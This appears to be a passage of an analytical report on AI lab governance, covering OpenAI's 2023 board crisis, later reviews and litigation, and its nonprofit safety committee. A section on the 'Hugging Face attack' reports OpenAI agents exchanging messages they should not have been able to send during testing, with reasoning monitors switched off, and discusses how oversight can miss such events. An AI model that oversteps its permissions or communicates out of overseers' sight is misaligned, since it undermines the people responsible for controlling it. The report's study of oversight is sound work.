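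How much the dismissal had to do with safety is also debatable. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board* argues that it was mostly about lying and ordinary management problems. Mowshowitz is very critical of Altman, so he has no obvious reason to play down the safety allegations. One former director testified that Altman's conduct had fostered a "toxic culture of lying" (Atkins, *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told*, 2026). But directors can hardly rely on a chief executive's safety claims if they doubt what that person says about everything else. According to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026), some directors read the documents as showing that Altman could not be trusted with the future of humanity.

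The public evidence on safety mainly concerns the GPT-4 approvals, the test in India and the review of GPT-4 Turbo. Together, these episodes gave the directors good reason to stop relying on Altman's word. They don't prove that he knowingly misled the board about safety, because only the episode of the GPT-4 approvals involves a specific false statement to directors, and no public evidence shows what he knew when he made it.

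### Why the board had to rely on insiders

The economists Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira offered one explanation for this kind of problem in *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007). In their model, a board both advises and monitors the chief executive. A chief executive who shares more information gets better advice, but the board can also use that information to interfere. A more independent board is more likely to interfere, so the chief executive has a stronger reason to withhold information from it. Shareholders can therefore sometimes do better with a board that is friendlier to management.

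Suppose a chief executive is deciding whether to tell the board about a problem with a new product. She would gain 5 points from the board's advice and lose 20 if it overruled her. A friendly board would overrule her 10% of the time, for an average loss of 2 points, so she tells it. An independent board would overrule her 40% of the time, for an average loss of 8 points, so she keeps quiet, and the board more likely to act on the problem doesn't hear about it.

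OpenAI's independent directors resembled the board in the model in some ways. They could dismiss Altman, did not work for him, and had little contact with most of his staff. Sutskever said he hadn't interacted with Toner or McCauley often in 2023, and saw McCauley at OpenAI's offices only about as often as the board met. The departures of 2023 made the board more willing to act against Altman, so by this theory he had more reason to withhold information from it. This prediction about incentives doesn't show that he withheld any. Toner also accused him of giving the board wrong information as well as too little, and the theory covers only withholding.

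The model also assumes that the board's information comes from the chief executive. At OpenAI it came from almost anywhere else.

| When | What the directors learned | How they learned it |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | OpenAI had launched ChatGPT | Social media |
| Late 2022 | GPT-4 features lacked safety approval | Toner asked for proof |
| Late 2022 | Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without a safety review | An employee spoke to a director in a hallway |
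| Summer 2023 | Altman owned the startup fund | A director overheard a dinner-party guest |
| Autumn 2023 | Senior colleagues accused Altman of a pattern of lying | Sutskever approached the directors, mostly with Murati's screenshots |

Of these, only Toner's request for proof was a check that a board could repeat at every meeting. It worked because she did not take Altman's word, although Delaware's rule on good-faith reliance would probably have protected her if she had. The rule could also protect directors who relied on a memo from their chief scientist, so they had little legal reason to check Sutskever's claims either.

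Private communication between two senior executives and three directors led the board to act. Murati had the messages, and Sutskever, as a board member, could approach the directors without going through Altman. Few companies have a chief scientist who sits on the board and is willing to accuse the chief executive, and even at OpenAI, Murati's evidence had no such route to the directors until Sutskever decided to approach them.

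Other insiders had reached similar conclusions, but no dismissal followed. Dario Amodei, who led safety work at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, kept more than 200 pages of notes, according to Tech Brew's summary of the *New Yorker* investigation, and wrote in them that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself." Amodei now runs one of OpenAI's main competitors, but he wrote the notes while he still worked at OpenAI. If he had sent them to the directors before he left at the end of 2020, the board would have had a warning from a second senior source almost three years before Sutskever's memo.

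Secrecy helped Sutskever's warning reach the directors, but it also made the warning harder to check. Any executive they questioned might have told Altman, who could then have rallied support before they voted. They could still have repeated Toner's question and asked the safety committee for a record of the GPT-4 Turbo approval, presenting both as routine and not mentioning the memo. That would have shown whether the review had taken place, but finding out whether Altman had lied about the lawyers' advice would still have required asking Kwon.

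## Why the dismissal did not hold

OpenAI's directors had more formal freedom to dismiss a chief executive than most boards do. OpenAI was a charity that controlled a business, so no shareholder could vote the directors out, and the independent directors owned no shares that might lose value. They had enough votes to dismiss Altman and did so, but five days later he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

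### The five days

According to Brockman, quoted in *OpenAI’s ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman* (O'Brien, 2023), Sutskever told Altman in a video meeting at noon on Friday 17 November 2023 that he was fired. Brockman, who chaired the board, learned in a separate call that he was losing his seat. The directors wanted him to stay on as president, but he resigned that day.

OpenAI (2023) announced that the decision to dismiss Altman followed "a deliberative review process" and that his lack of candour had hindered the board's work. The announcement described no incident, and the company declined to tell reporters what he had been less than candid about.

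Microsoft had pledged $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied much of the computing power that ran its models. At first it accepted the dismissal and said it remained committed to Murati, the interim chief executive, and her team. But Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had received no warning, as Courthouse News reported from the 2026 trial. Nadella asked the directors to explain the announcement and felt that "they could have explained to me what are the incidents", according to Slashdot's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Testifies In OpenAI Trial*. They gave him no details, so he called the episode "amateur city" and guessed that jealousy or poor communication was to blame.

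By Saturday, Nadella had Microsoft's lawyers drawing up papers for a new company to house OpenAI's staff, according to court documents described in California Insider's *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership With OpenAI*. The American Bazaar reported that he feared employees would leave en masse, which he said would hurt both Microsoft and OpenAI.

The directors were also losing the staff's support. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees to say "There's been an evil coup". OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would collapse without Altman, and that its collapse would be contrary to its mission. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever recalls Toner replying bluntly that letting the company collapse would be consistent with the mission.

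That position is defensible for a charity, because its directors owe their duty to the mission, and closing a business that endangers the public could serve that mission. But OpenAI's directors had shown the staff no evidence of such a danger, and Sutskever thought destroying the company would have been wrong in the circumstances.

Sutskever also described a proposal that weekend for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He did not know which side had reached out first. He remembered a call on which Anthropic's leaders were excited but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once. He opposed the merger, and recalled that the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all.

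Marketing AI Institute reported that Toner publicly disputed this account, and Mowshowitz considers her denial highly credible. The directors still seem to have considered a merger, at least briefly. It might have given them a new chief executive and enough researchers to survive a mass resignation. It would also have handed OpenAI to a competitor that Toner had just praised in print, which would probably have angered the staff even more.

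Fortune (2023) reported that Murati, whom the board had chosen to run the company, moved to rehire Altman. On Sunday the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. Late that night Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead its new AI research team.

On Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow Altman and Brockman to Microsoft unless the whole board resigned and both men returned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone, and that the directors had never provided written evidence for their allegations despite many requests. Sutskever also signed, and later testified that he did so to keep the company from being destroyed, according to Fortune (2026).

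Many employees also had a lot of money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was arranging to buy shares from them at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt.

The two sides reached an agreement on Tuesday 21 November. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo was the only member to stay (Fortune, 2023). Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chairman, and Summers, a former US treasury secretary, took the third seat. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer. The old directors won some concessions, since Altman and Brockman did not immediately get their board seats back and the new board promised an independent review.

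At the trial, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo questioned Altman about his conditions for returning, which included removing the original board and vetting a new one with Nadella's approval (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*). Nadella denied demanding Altman's reinstatement and said Microsoft was trying to stabilise OpenAI (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

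### What the board did not control

The directors controlled the post of chief executive, but other people controlled most of what made OpenAI valuable.

| What OpenAI depended on | Who could withdraw it |
|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers | The employees, who could resign together |
| Computing power | Microsoft |
| Cash for employees' shares | The investors in the planned sale |

California law lets almost any employee leave for a competitor, so the board could not have used contracts to stop the staff from leaving. Microsoft already had a licence to use OpenAI's models, so the employees could have resumed much of their work at Microsoft. The charity would still have controlled the business, but it might have had only a few dozen employees left.

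In a 2024 podcast that Molo played to the jury, Altman said that the board had the legal ability to fire him but that "in practice it didn't quite work", and he called this a governance failure. When OpenAI's lawyer questioned him, he added that the outgoing board had technically fired him, rehired him and appointed its successors. That is correct, but the directors rehired him and appointed their successors under the threat of losing nearly all the staff.

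An invented example shows why so many people might sign such a letter. Suppose an employee has shares worth $1 million at the planned sale price. She thinks the sale is 90% likely to go ahead if the chief executive returns and 20% likely if he doesn't. His return therefore raises her expected proceeds by $700,000, and signing carries little risk because Microsoft has promised her a job. She might give up the money if she learned that he had hidden a failed weapons test, but she has little reason to if the board tells her only that he lacked candour.

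The number of signatures is therefore weak evidence that Altman was honest. People may have signed for reasons other than money. Sutskever testified that he was not worried about losing his shares, yet he signed the letter demanding Altman's return soon after accusing him of a pattern of lying.

### Weak evidence and poor handling

Perhaps a better-prepared board would have won. Sutskever seriously misjudged the employees, expecting them not to feel strongly either way about the dismissal. The directors had also given Altman no chance to answer the allegations, and most of their screenshots came from Murati.

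The board relied on Mira Murati both for evidence against Altman and to run the company after his dismissal. Hagey reported in the *Wall Street Journal* that the directors felt unable to tell the staff how much of the evidence had come from her. By then she was helping to lead the campaign for Altman's return. A board that promises to keep a source secret may be unable to defend its decision without breaking that promise.

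Mowshowitz blames the failure largely on this silence. He argues that if the board, Murati and Sutskever had explained their reasons from the start, the dismissal would have held and Murati could have become the permanent chief executive. Microsoft was willing to work with her on the first day, which gives his argument some support. If Nadella had received documentation of two incidents that afternoon, he might have hesitated to offer Altman a job, and the staff's threat to leave would have been much less credible if they had nowhere to go.

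The directors could have published at least one of their reasons without exposing Murati. Toner had looked into the GPT-4 safety approvals herself, so the board could have said which approvals were missing and what Altman had told it. That would have given a specific claim for the staff to check and Altman to answer, though it would not have shown that he lied.

Later events suggest that publishing the evidence might not have been enough to make the dismissal hold. By May 2026 witnesses had given much of the evidence publicly and under oath, yet Altman remained chief executive of a company that investors valued at $852 billion. This is only a rough test of what would have happened in 2023, because by 2026 the allegations were old and the board supported him. Still, it suggests that investors and staff can tolerate serious allegations against a leader who is making them rich.

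Both explanations are probably partly right. The staff and Microsoft had the power to reverse the decision however well the board handled it. But stronger evidence could have made them less willing to use that power, because Nadella would have had to defend hiring someone the board had publicly accused of making a specific false statement about safety.

### The WilmerHale review

The review was the first full attempt to establish the facts, and it began only after Altman returned. Altman and Taylor promised staff, in messages published in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*, that the new directors would oversee it. The board assigned the oversight to Taylor and Summers, who interviewed several law firms and chose two lawyers from WilmerHale, a large American firm. Leaving out D'Angelo made sense because he was a witness to the events.

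Taylor and Summers had not been on the board that dismissed Altman, and Sutskever testified that he knew of no reason to doubt their independence. But both had joined under the agreement that brought Altman back, and the staff letter had suggested Taylor as a new director. In the message announcing his return, Altman thanked both men for doing "an incredible amount to support the mission" during the crisis. If the review had found that Altman deceived the old board, they would have had to consider dismissing him again, only months after almost the entire staff had threatened to leave over his first dismissal.

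The lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, including some with former directors. They also looked at issues beyond those the old board had raised. Their inquiry was far wider than the one Enron's lawyers made into Watkins's warning.

On 8 March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of WilmerHale's findings and announced that Altman would rejoin the board. WilmerHale found that trust had broken down between Altman and the old directors, and that they had acted within their "broad discretion" but hurriedly, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond. According to the summary, they did not act out of concern about the safety or security of OpenAI's products, the pace of its AI development, its finances, or what it had told investors and customers.

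The summary leaves out whether Altman had been truthful with the board. WilmerHale concluded that the November announcement, which accused Altman of a lack of candour, "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales". This means only that the directors had stated their real reasons. Those reasons could have been mistaken, so the finding doesn't establish that Altman misled the board. The finding that his conduct "did not mandate removal" means that the board was free to keep him. It doesn't clear him, because a board could keep a chief executive who had misled it once.

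The summary is also somewhat at odds with the old board's November announcement, which described a deliberative process. WilmerHale found that the board had acted on an "abridged timeframe" and without a full inquiry. The lawyers may have regarded this as procedural, separate from the board's reasons for the dismissal.

Taylor said the review had concluded that the old board acted in good faith but did not anticipate the instability that followed, according to OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024). The same article says the lawyers had submitted "their report". Two years later, according to Tech Brew's summary, the *New Yorker* found that they had never produced a written one. OpenAI's announcement fits the later account, since it says WilmerHale briefed the committee several times but never mentions a report.

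A board can have sound reasons for taking findings orally. Musk had first sued OpenAI on 29 February, eight days before the announcement, and his lawyers might have tried to obtain a written report. Witnesses may also speak more freely if they don't expect the press to quote them. But OpenAI elected three more directors on the day it published the summary. Without a written report, they and anyone who joined later had to rely on what others told them about the findings, and the board could not easily compare any new complaint about Altman with what the lawyers had found.

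Taylor and Summers defended the outcome in *The Economist* in May 2024. They wrote that the review had rejected the idea that safety concerns required replacing Altman, and that they had found him highly forthcoming during six months of almost daily contact. Their experience deserves some weight, although a chief executive who has just lost and regained his job has every reason to be open with the new board. D'Angelo's position is perhaps better evidence in Altman's favour, because he had voted for the dismissal and was on the board when Taylor announced that it had "unanimously concluded" that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders. But his support may also have been influenced by what happened the last time the board removed them.

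Toner and McCauley responded to the summary with a joint statement saying they had told the investigators that deception, manipulation and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable. In 2025, OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever whether he had any reason to question the integrity of the investigation. Sutskever replied that he had been too far removed from it to judge.

### The verdict in Musk v. OpenAI

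The public saw far more of the evidence through Musk's lawsuit than through the review. At the three-week trial in Oakland, California, Altman had to answer the accusation under oath. He testified, "I was not trying to deceive the board," and said he felt bad about the misunderstandings.

On 18 May 2026, the nine jurors deliberated for about two hours and found that Musk had missed the legal deadline for suing. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims the same day, according to the Associated Press's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The court therefore did not decide whether Altman had been truthful. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) reported that Musk said he would appeal.

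Musk accused Altman and Brockman of betraying a charity and enriching themselves. Even a ruling on the merits of those claims, for either side, might not have settled what Altman told his directors about safety approvals.

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified for Musk as an expert witness that a nonprofit board may properly fire a chief executive who isn't advancing its mission. Molo asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer replied that no board could accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. But Murati testified that she had made sure the review took place, so at least the first part of the assumption was probably wrong. Schizer's broader point, that a board can't tolerate unreliable information from its chief executive, doesn't depend on that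 assumption.

### Nvidia's chief executive

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it, but agreed to reinstate him within five days. The board had the legal power to remove him but could not keep the support of the company's staff. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board resigned and Altman returned. The board had also given few details of its reasons, which made it harder to persuade employees and investors that the dismissal was justified.

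The pressure on the board was similar, though. Huang offered to return, but Nvidia's chairman replied that the board "does not intend" to bring him back (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*). Current and former staff, investors and others in the industry signed a petition for his return. On Sunday 22 November, President Trump publicly called for Nvidia to reinstate him. The board voted unanimously to do so the next day, after hearing from senior government officials (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*).

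*Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (Huamani and Madhani, 2026) reports that Nvidia's shares opened 33% higher at $165.57. The rise was about $41 a share, or a quarter of the new price. Some of it may have reflected relief that the government had no objection, but few directors would find it easy to keep a leader out if doing so cost shareholders anything like that much.

The board said it believed Huang was the right person to lead Nvidia. One governance expert thought the decision showed a "lack of courage", according to CBS News' *Huang's return as Nvidia CEO raises questions about its board, experts said* (2026). The attorney general had said the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang, but congressional committees and Nvidia itself were still investigating. As at OpenAI, the chief executive returned before anyone had finished establishing the facts.

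## OpenAI's nonprofit control, profit cap and safety committee

OpenAI's directors could dismiss Altman in 2023 without asking any investor, because a charity controlled the business. The charity still controls it, but under terms that OpenAI agreed on with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in 2025. Since Altman's dismissal, OpenAI has also added a board committee that can stop a model's release.

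### The profit cap, 2019 to 2025

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. By 2019 it wanted billions of dollars for computing power, so it set up a "capped-profit" company that could take investors' money (OpenAI, 2019). Investors and employees could earn returns up to a limit, and anything above it went to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the company.

OpenAI capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. In TechCrunch's example, someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If that investor's share of the profits would otherwise have reached $3 billion, the nonprofit would have received the other $2 billion. OpenAI negotiated the cap with each investor and expected later investors to get lower multiples. The forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* cites 2023 press reports that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, an increase OpenAI had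 not acknowledged. At that rate, a cap of 100 times would become about 250 times in five years.

A profit cap reduces what investors gain from a false safety claim only if their returns are near or above the cap. Suppose a chief executive hides a failed weapons test, and this raises the total return on a hypothetical $10 million stake. If the higher return is still below the cap, the investor keeps the whole gain.

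| Return if the test becomes known | Return if it stays hidden | Investor's gain without a cap | Investor's gain with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 million | $700 million | $300 million | $300 million |
| $800 million | $1.4 billion | $600 million | $200 million |
| $1.2 billion | $2 billion | $800 million | Nothing |

The cap makes no difference when the stake is worth $400 million. If the stake is already worth $1.2 billion, the charity receives the whole gain, which removes one motive for lying. But a chief executive who wanted to beat a competitor, or who thought the charity would spend the money well, would still have a reason to hide the test.

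The cap also gave the directors no new information. Whatever the stake was worth, they would learn of the failed test only if somebody told them or they found the results themselves. OpenAI's rules let only a minority of directors hold a stake in the business, and only directors without one could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. These rules probably made the board more willing to act on bad news, but no more likely to learn of it.

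### The agreement with two states

OpenAI originally planned to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the state's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, began reviewing the plan in October 2024. After she and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed OpenAI, it agreed to leave the nonprofit in control.

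In October 2025 the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. The profit cap ended and investors received ordinary shares. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists the Foundation's stake as 26%, then worth about $130 billion, and Microsoft's as roughly 27%. Employees, former employees and other investors held the rest.

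The Foundation therefore has a large financial stake in the company it oversees. If it held back a model and OpenAI's value fell by 5%, that stake would lose $6.5 billion. Under the cap, the nonprofit was due only the profits above investors' limits, so delaying one product would probably have mattered less to its finances.

OpenAI's commitments to California are in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), and Delaware obtained very similar ones.

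| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Safety decisions | The company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns | The memorandum does not define which decisions count |
| Safety and Security Committee | It belongs to the Foundation and can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it | The Foundation may change the committee's authority after giving the state notice |
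| Nonprofit-only directors | The committee's chair, plus one more within a year | Everyone else may sit on both boards |
| Staff and resources | The company must supply what the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission | No minimum for the committee |
| Notice to the state | 21 days before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a new company mission, a loss of its right to appoint directors, or a headquarters leaving California | No duty to report a safety incident |
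| Meetings with the state | Senior company staff every quarter, and some Foundation directors twice a year | The state relies on what OpenAI tells it |

The rule on safety decisions is probably the most valuable of these. Directors of a public benefit corporation normally have to weigh profit against purpose, but OpenAI's directors can vote to hold back a dangerous model without considering what it would cost shareholders. The rule doesn't help if the chief executive has falsely told them that the model is safe, because they would then approve the release even if they considered only the mission, as the memorandum requires.

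The rule's scope is also unclear. If managers left a monitoring system off during a test to save computing power, they could call this a safety decision or a budget decision. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of advocates critical of the restructuring, notes that OpenAI has not published its interpretation of "safety and security". OpenAI also has not published the contract that gives the committee the right to approve the company's safety decisions.

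Several of the protections last only while the Foundation holds a special class of shares, which give it the power to appoint the company's directors. The Foundation's board decides whether to give those shares up. California would get 21 days' notice of a change of control, but the memorandum does not give the state a veto.

### Who sits on the two boards

The OpenAI Foundation's board has 11 members, nine of whom also sit on the company's board. Bret Taylor chairs both. The others on both boards are Altman, Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi, Nicole Seligman, David Vélez and Robin Vince. In July 2026, the Foundation announced the appointments of Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Vince, who runs the bank BNY. Not For Private Gain objected that both banks are prominent OpenAI customers, which might create conflicts of interest.

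Only two directors, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, serve solely on the Foundation's board. Kolter chairs the Safety and Security Committee and heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The Foundation appointed Christiano on 9 September 2026. He led OpenAI's research on AI alignment from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He is also a senior adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will stay out of all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations, according to the Foundation.

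Christiano's appointment met the deadline for a second nonprofit-only director with about seven weeks to spare. It also gave the committee another member who can judge from a technical report whether a model's test was too easy. He attends the company's board as a non-voting observer.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three, stressing that these were subjective estimates. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He wrote that his joining neither endorsed nor criticized OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge every lab by "externally verifiable behavior and results". By that standard, the public should not treat his presence on the committee as evidence that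 OpenAI's safety claims are true.

The appointment did little to change the balance of votes. The chief executive works for the company, so its board would normally decide whether to dismiss him, and neither Kolter nor Christiano can vote there. They could ask the Foundation's board to replace the company's directors. If that takes a simple majority, they would need six of 11 votes, including at least four from people who sit on both boards and would be voting to remove their colleagues or themselves.

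### What the safety committee can find out

OpenAI (2024) announced the committee in May 2024, with Taylor as chair and Altman among the four directors who led it. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Altman has since left it, and in September 2024 the board gave it authority to oversee safety practices across OpenAI.

Kolter testified in May 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit, that the committee had twice formally asked the company to delay a model, and had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review. He said nobody had pushed back. This is good evidence that the committee can constrain the company, at least when it asks for a delay rather than a cancellation. OpenAI has not publicly said which models were involved or what the committee was worried about.

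Kolter may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He also receives the information that its directors regularly get and anything else they receive about safety. This stops a chief executive from telling the directors about a problem and leaving Kolter out. But if the chief executive does not tell the directors, these rights don't help Kolter, because they cover only what the board receives. He would not have learned about Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India through them, for example.

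The committee can also seek information without waiting for a briefing. The memorandum entitles the Foundation to reasonable access to the company's employees, research and models, so Kolter could ask to see a test log or speak to the engineer who ran the test. If management refused, the Foundation's board could insist, because it decides what is reasonable when the Foundation and the company disagree. However, nine of that board's 11 members, including the chief executive, also sit on the company's board.

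The Hugging Face attack shows how much a committee could miss if it did not ask questions. Not For Private Gain's account draws on OpenAI's disclosures. In May, a team at OpenAI noticed that its agents were exchanging messages they should not have been able to send, but did not understand what this meant. On 27 June, staff responding to suspicious activity traced it to a cybersecurity test and advised that stopping the test "was not required". OpenAI paused its cybersecurity tests after an internal server crashed on 4 July, then resumed them three days later. The monitors that read models' written reasoning were not running on these tests.

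The public does not know whether the committee heard about any of this before the attack. If nobody told it, staff could easily have thought the matter was minor and had no intent to deceive. But a committee that hears only what managers consider important would also miss a problem that a chief executive had told managers to play down. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing the company's investigation of the attack, so by now its members should have been able to ask who knew what, and when.

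The attack also took place during testing, before any release. The committee has authority over model development as well as release, so it could have required better isolation or monitoring. A committee that focused on reviewing finished models would have acted too late.

Part-time directors can't do much of this work themselves. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. At ten seconds each, a committee member would need about 194 hours, or nearly five working weeks, to read them all. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff to help oversee the company, although the Foundation had hired people to make grants. As of September 2026, the Foundation had no chief executive.

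At the trial, a lawyer asked Taylor whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research. He indicated that it did not, and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The question was only about research staff, so the committee may still have other help, and may well borrow employees from the company. But those employees would return to jobs under the chief executive whose claims they had been checking, and might hesitate to report that a claim was false.

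The Foundation could fix this without anyone's permission. It holds shares worth well over $100 billion, and the memorandum already gives it a claim on the company's models and staff. If it employed three or four engineers who were allowed to read test logs and incident records directly, the committee would have a source of information that the chief executive does not control. The company would then find it harder to answer Kolter's requests for more data with a carefully written summary.

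Some people inside OpenAI have taken complaints to the safety committee, including three safety researchers who addressed an open letter to it after OpenAI fired them (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*).

### The argument over shared directors

Critics think directors who sit on both boards have a conflict of interest. The Foundation's directors owe their duty to the mission, while the company's investors want a high share price, and OpenAI is preparing to sell shares to the public. One critic, Robert Weissman, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. But the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman in 2023, although he was reinstated five days later. Kolter's later testimony about two delays is also evidence against Weissman's claim.

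The *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign document published a year after the restructuring, concludes that OpenAI has met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". It calls the overlap a structural conflict of interest and says Christiano's appointment looks like a public relations move. It also alleges a pattern of self-dealing, citing among other examples a $20 billion contract between OpenAI and the chipmaker Cerebras, and it lists Altman, Greg Brockman and D'Angelo as Cerebras shareholders. Altman testified that he generally stepped aside from decisions in which he might have a conflict. D'Angelo is also on the Safety and Security Committee, according to Inside Philanthropy. If he does own Cerebras shares, a decision to slow down training could cost him money. That is a reason for him to disclose the stake, but it doesn't prove that the stake has affected his judgment.

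The Report Card is based on public documents, but it is sometimes less careful than that suggests. It counts OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, among the safety teams that OpenAI has dissolved. The *Financial Times* reported this, but OpenAI disputes it and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The Report Card also states that the memorandum requires the Foundation to staff its safety committee properly. The actual term is weaker and requires only that the company provide what the Foundation reasonably requests.

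OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to "avoid fragmented governance" and make sure the mission and commercial success advance together. There is a reasonable case for this, because directors who attend the company's meetings hear about its products, finances and staff, and can raise a safety concern before executives have committed to a launch date. They also vote on the company's budget and on who runs it. A wholly separate charity might receive a polished report twice a year and have little idea what to ask. The independent directors of 2023 had strong formal powers and no shares, but they learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media.

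The formal conflict over safety decisions is also smaller than critics suggest, because the memorandum requires directors to put the mission first on both boards. The company must train shared directors in their separate duties each year, although its own chief compliance officer gives the training with outside lawyers.

The overlap also makes it harder to detect a deceptive leader, because nine people who believe a false claim at the company's board meeting will still believe it when they meet later as the Foundation's board. Appointing separate directors would not solve this if they relied on the same briefing, and they would know less about the business. It would make more sense to keep a few shared directors and add more directors like Kolter and Christiano, supported by staff who can examine the evidence themselves.

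### What an attorney general could do

In most companies, only shareholders and regulators can sue directors over how they run the business. A charity has no shareholders, so a state attorney general takes on part of their role. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. California's attorney general supervises charities that operate or hold assets in California.

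How either could respond to a false safety claim would depend on whom the chief executive had misled. If OpenAI gave California false information during the 2025 review, Bonta could argue that the agreement no longer binds him. He relied solely on what OpenAI told him, and agreed not to object to the restructuring on condition that it had left out no important facts. But a court would be reluctant to unwind the restructuring after investors had put billions of dollars into the new company.

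The memorandum is harder to apply to a lie to the safety committee. It gives Kolter a right to the same information as the company's board, so a chief executive who told the board about a failed test but kept it from him would breach that right. No specific term would clearly cover a chief executive who told both that the model had passed. But Altman is also a director of the Foundation, and Delaware law requires directors to be loyal to their organisation. An attorney general could argue that a director who deliberately misled the others about safety had broken that duty. Disputes over the memorandum go to a court in San Francisco, and the document sets no fine for a breach.

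States can also sue over what a company tells the public. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and Altman, alleging that they had concealed serious risks of ChatGPT (Associated Press, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*, 2026). The claims include fraudulent misrepresentation (PPC Land, 2026). The Florida Office of the Attorney General seeks to hold Altman personally liable for what it calls reckless and willful conduct. Florida has no agreement with OpenAI about its structure, so any state with a similar consumer law could bring such a case.

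California followed on 16 November. In the California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), Bonta alleged that OpenAI had "misled and endangered the public" by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports that the suit attributes the Hugging Face attack to this lack of safeguards. California still has to prove these allegations. Bonta had some reason not to sue, since the memorandum credits OpenAI with more than $1 billion a year in benefits to the state's economy. His decision to do so suggests that an attorney general can be more willing than a lab's investors or staff to confront it.

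But Bonta's office was slow to learn of the problem. The memorandum did not require OpenAI to report the agents' behaviour in May or June. The attack became public in July, and California opened its investigation in September (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). At the end of that month, it served an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

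A subpoena is a powerful way to prove a case, because the company can't simply decline to answer as it could with a journalist or a member of Congress. It is much less useful for detection, because the office has to suspect something before it can decide what to demand. In this case, it began its formal investigation only after the attack was public. The memorandum lets California hire experts at the Foundation's expense, but only to review changes that require 21 days' notice, such as a sale of control, so the state could not use that term to hire someone to repeat a biology test.

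California could use the quarterly meetings to help detect a deceptive leader. It can request extra meetings and has a say in the agenda, so it could ask OpenAI's executives in writing each time whether any model has failed a safety test, or entered a system without permission, since the last meeting. An honest executive could answer in a few minutes, while a dishonest one would have to refuse, which would itself be a warning, or give the state a specific false statement that investigators could later compare with the company's records.

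## Anthropic's trust and the labs controlled by founders

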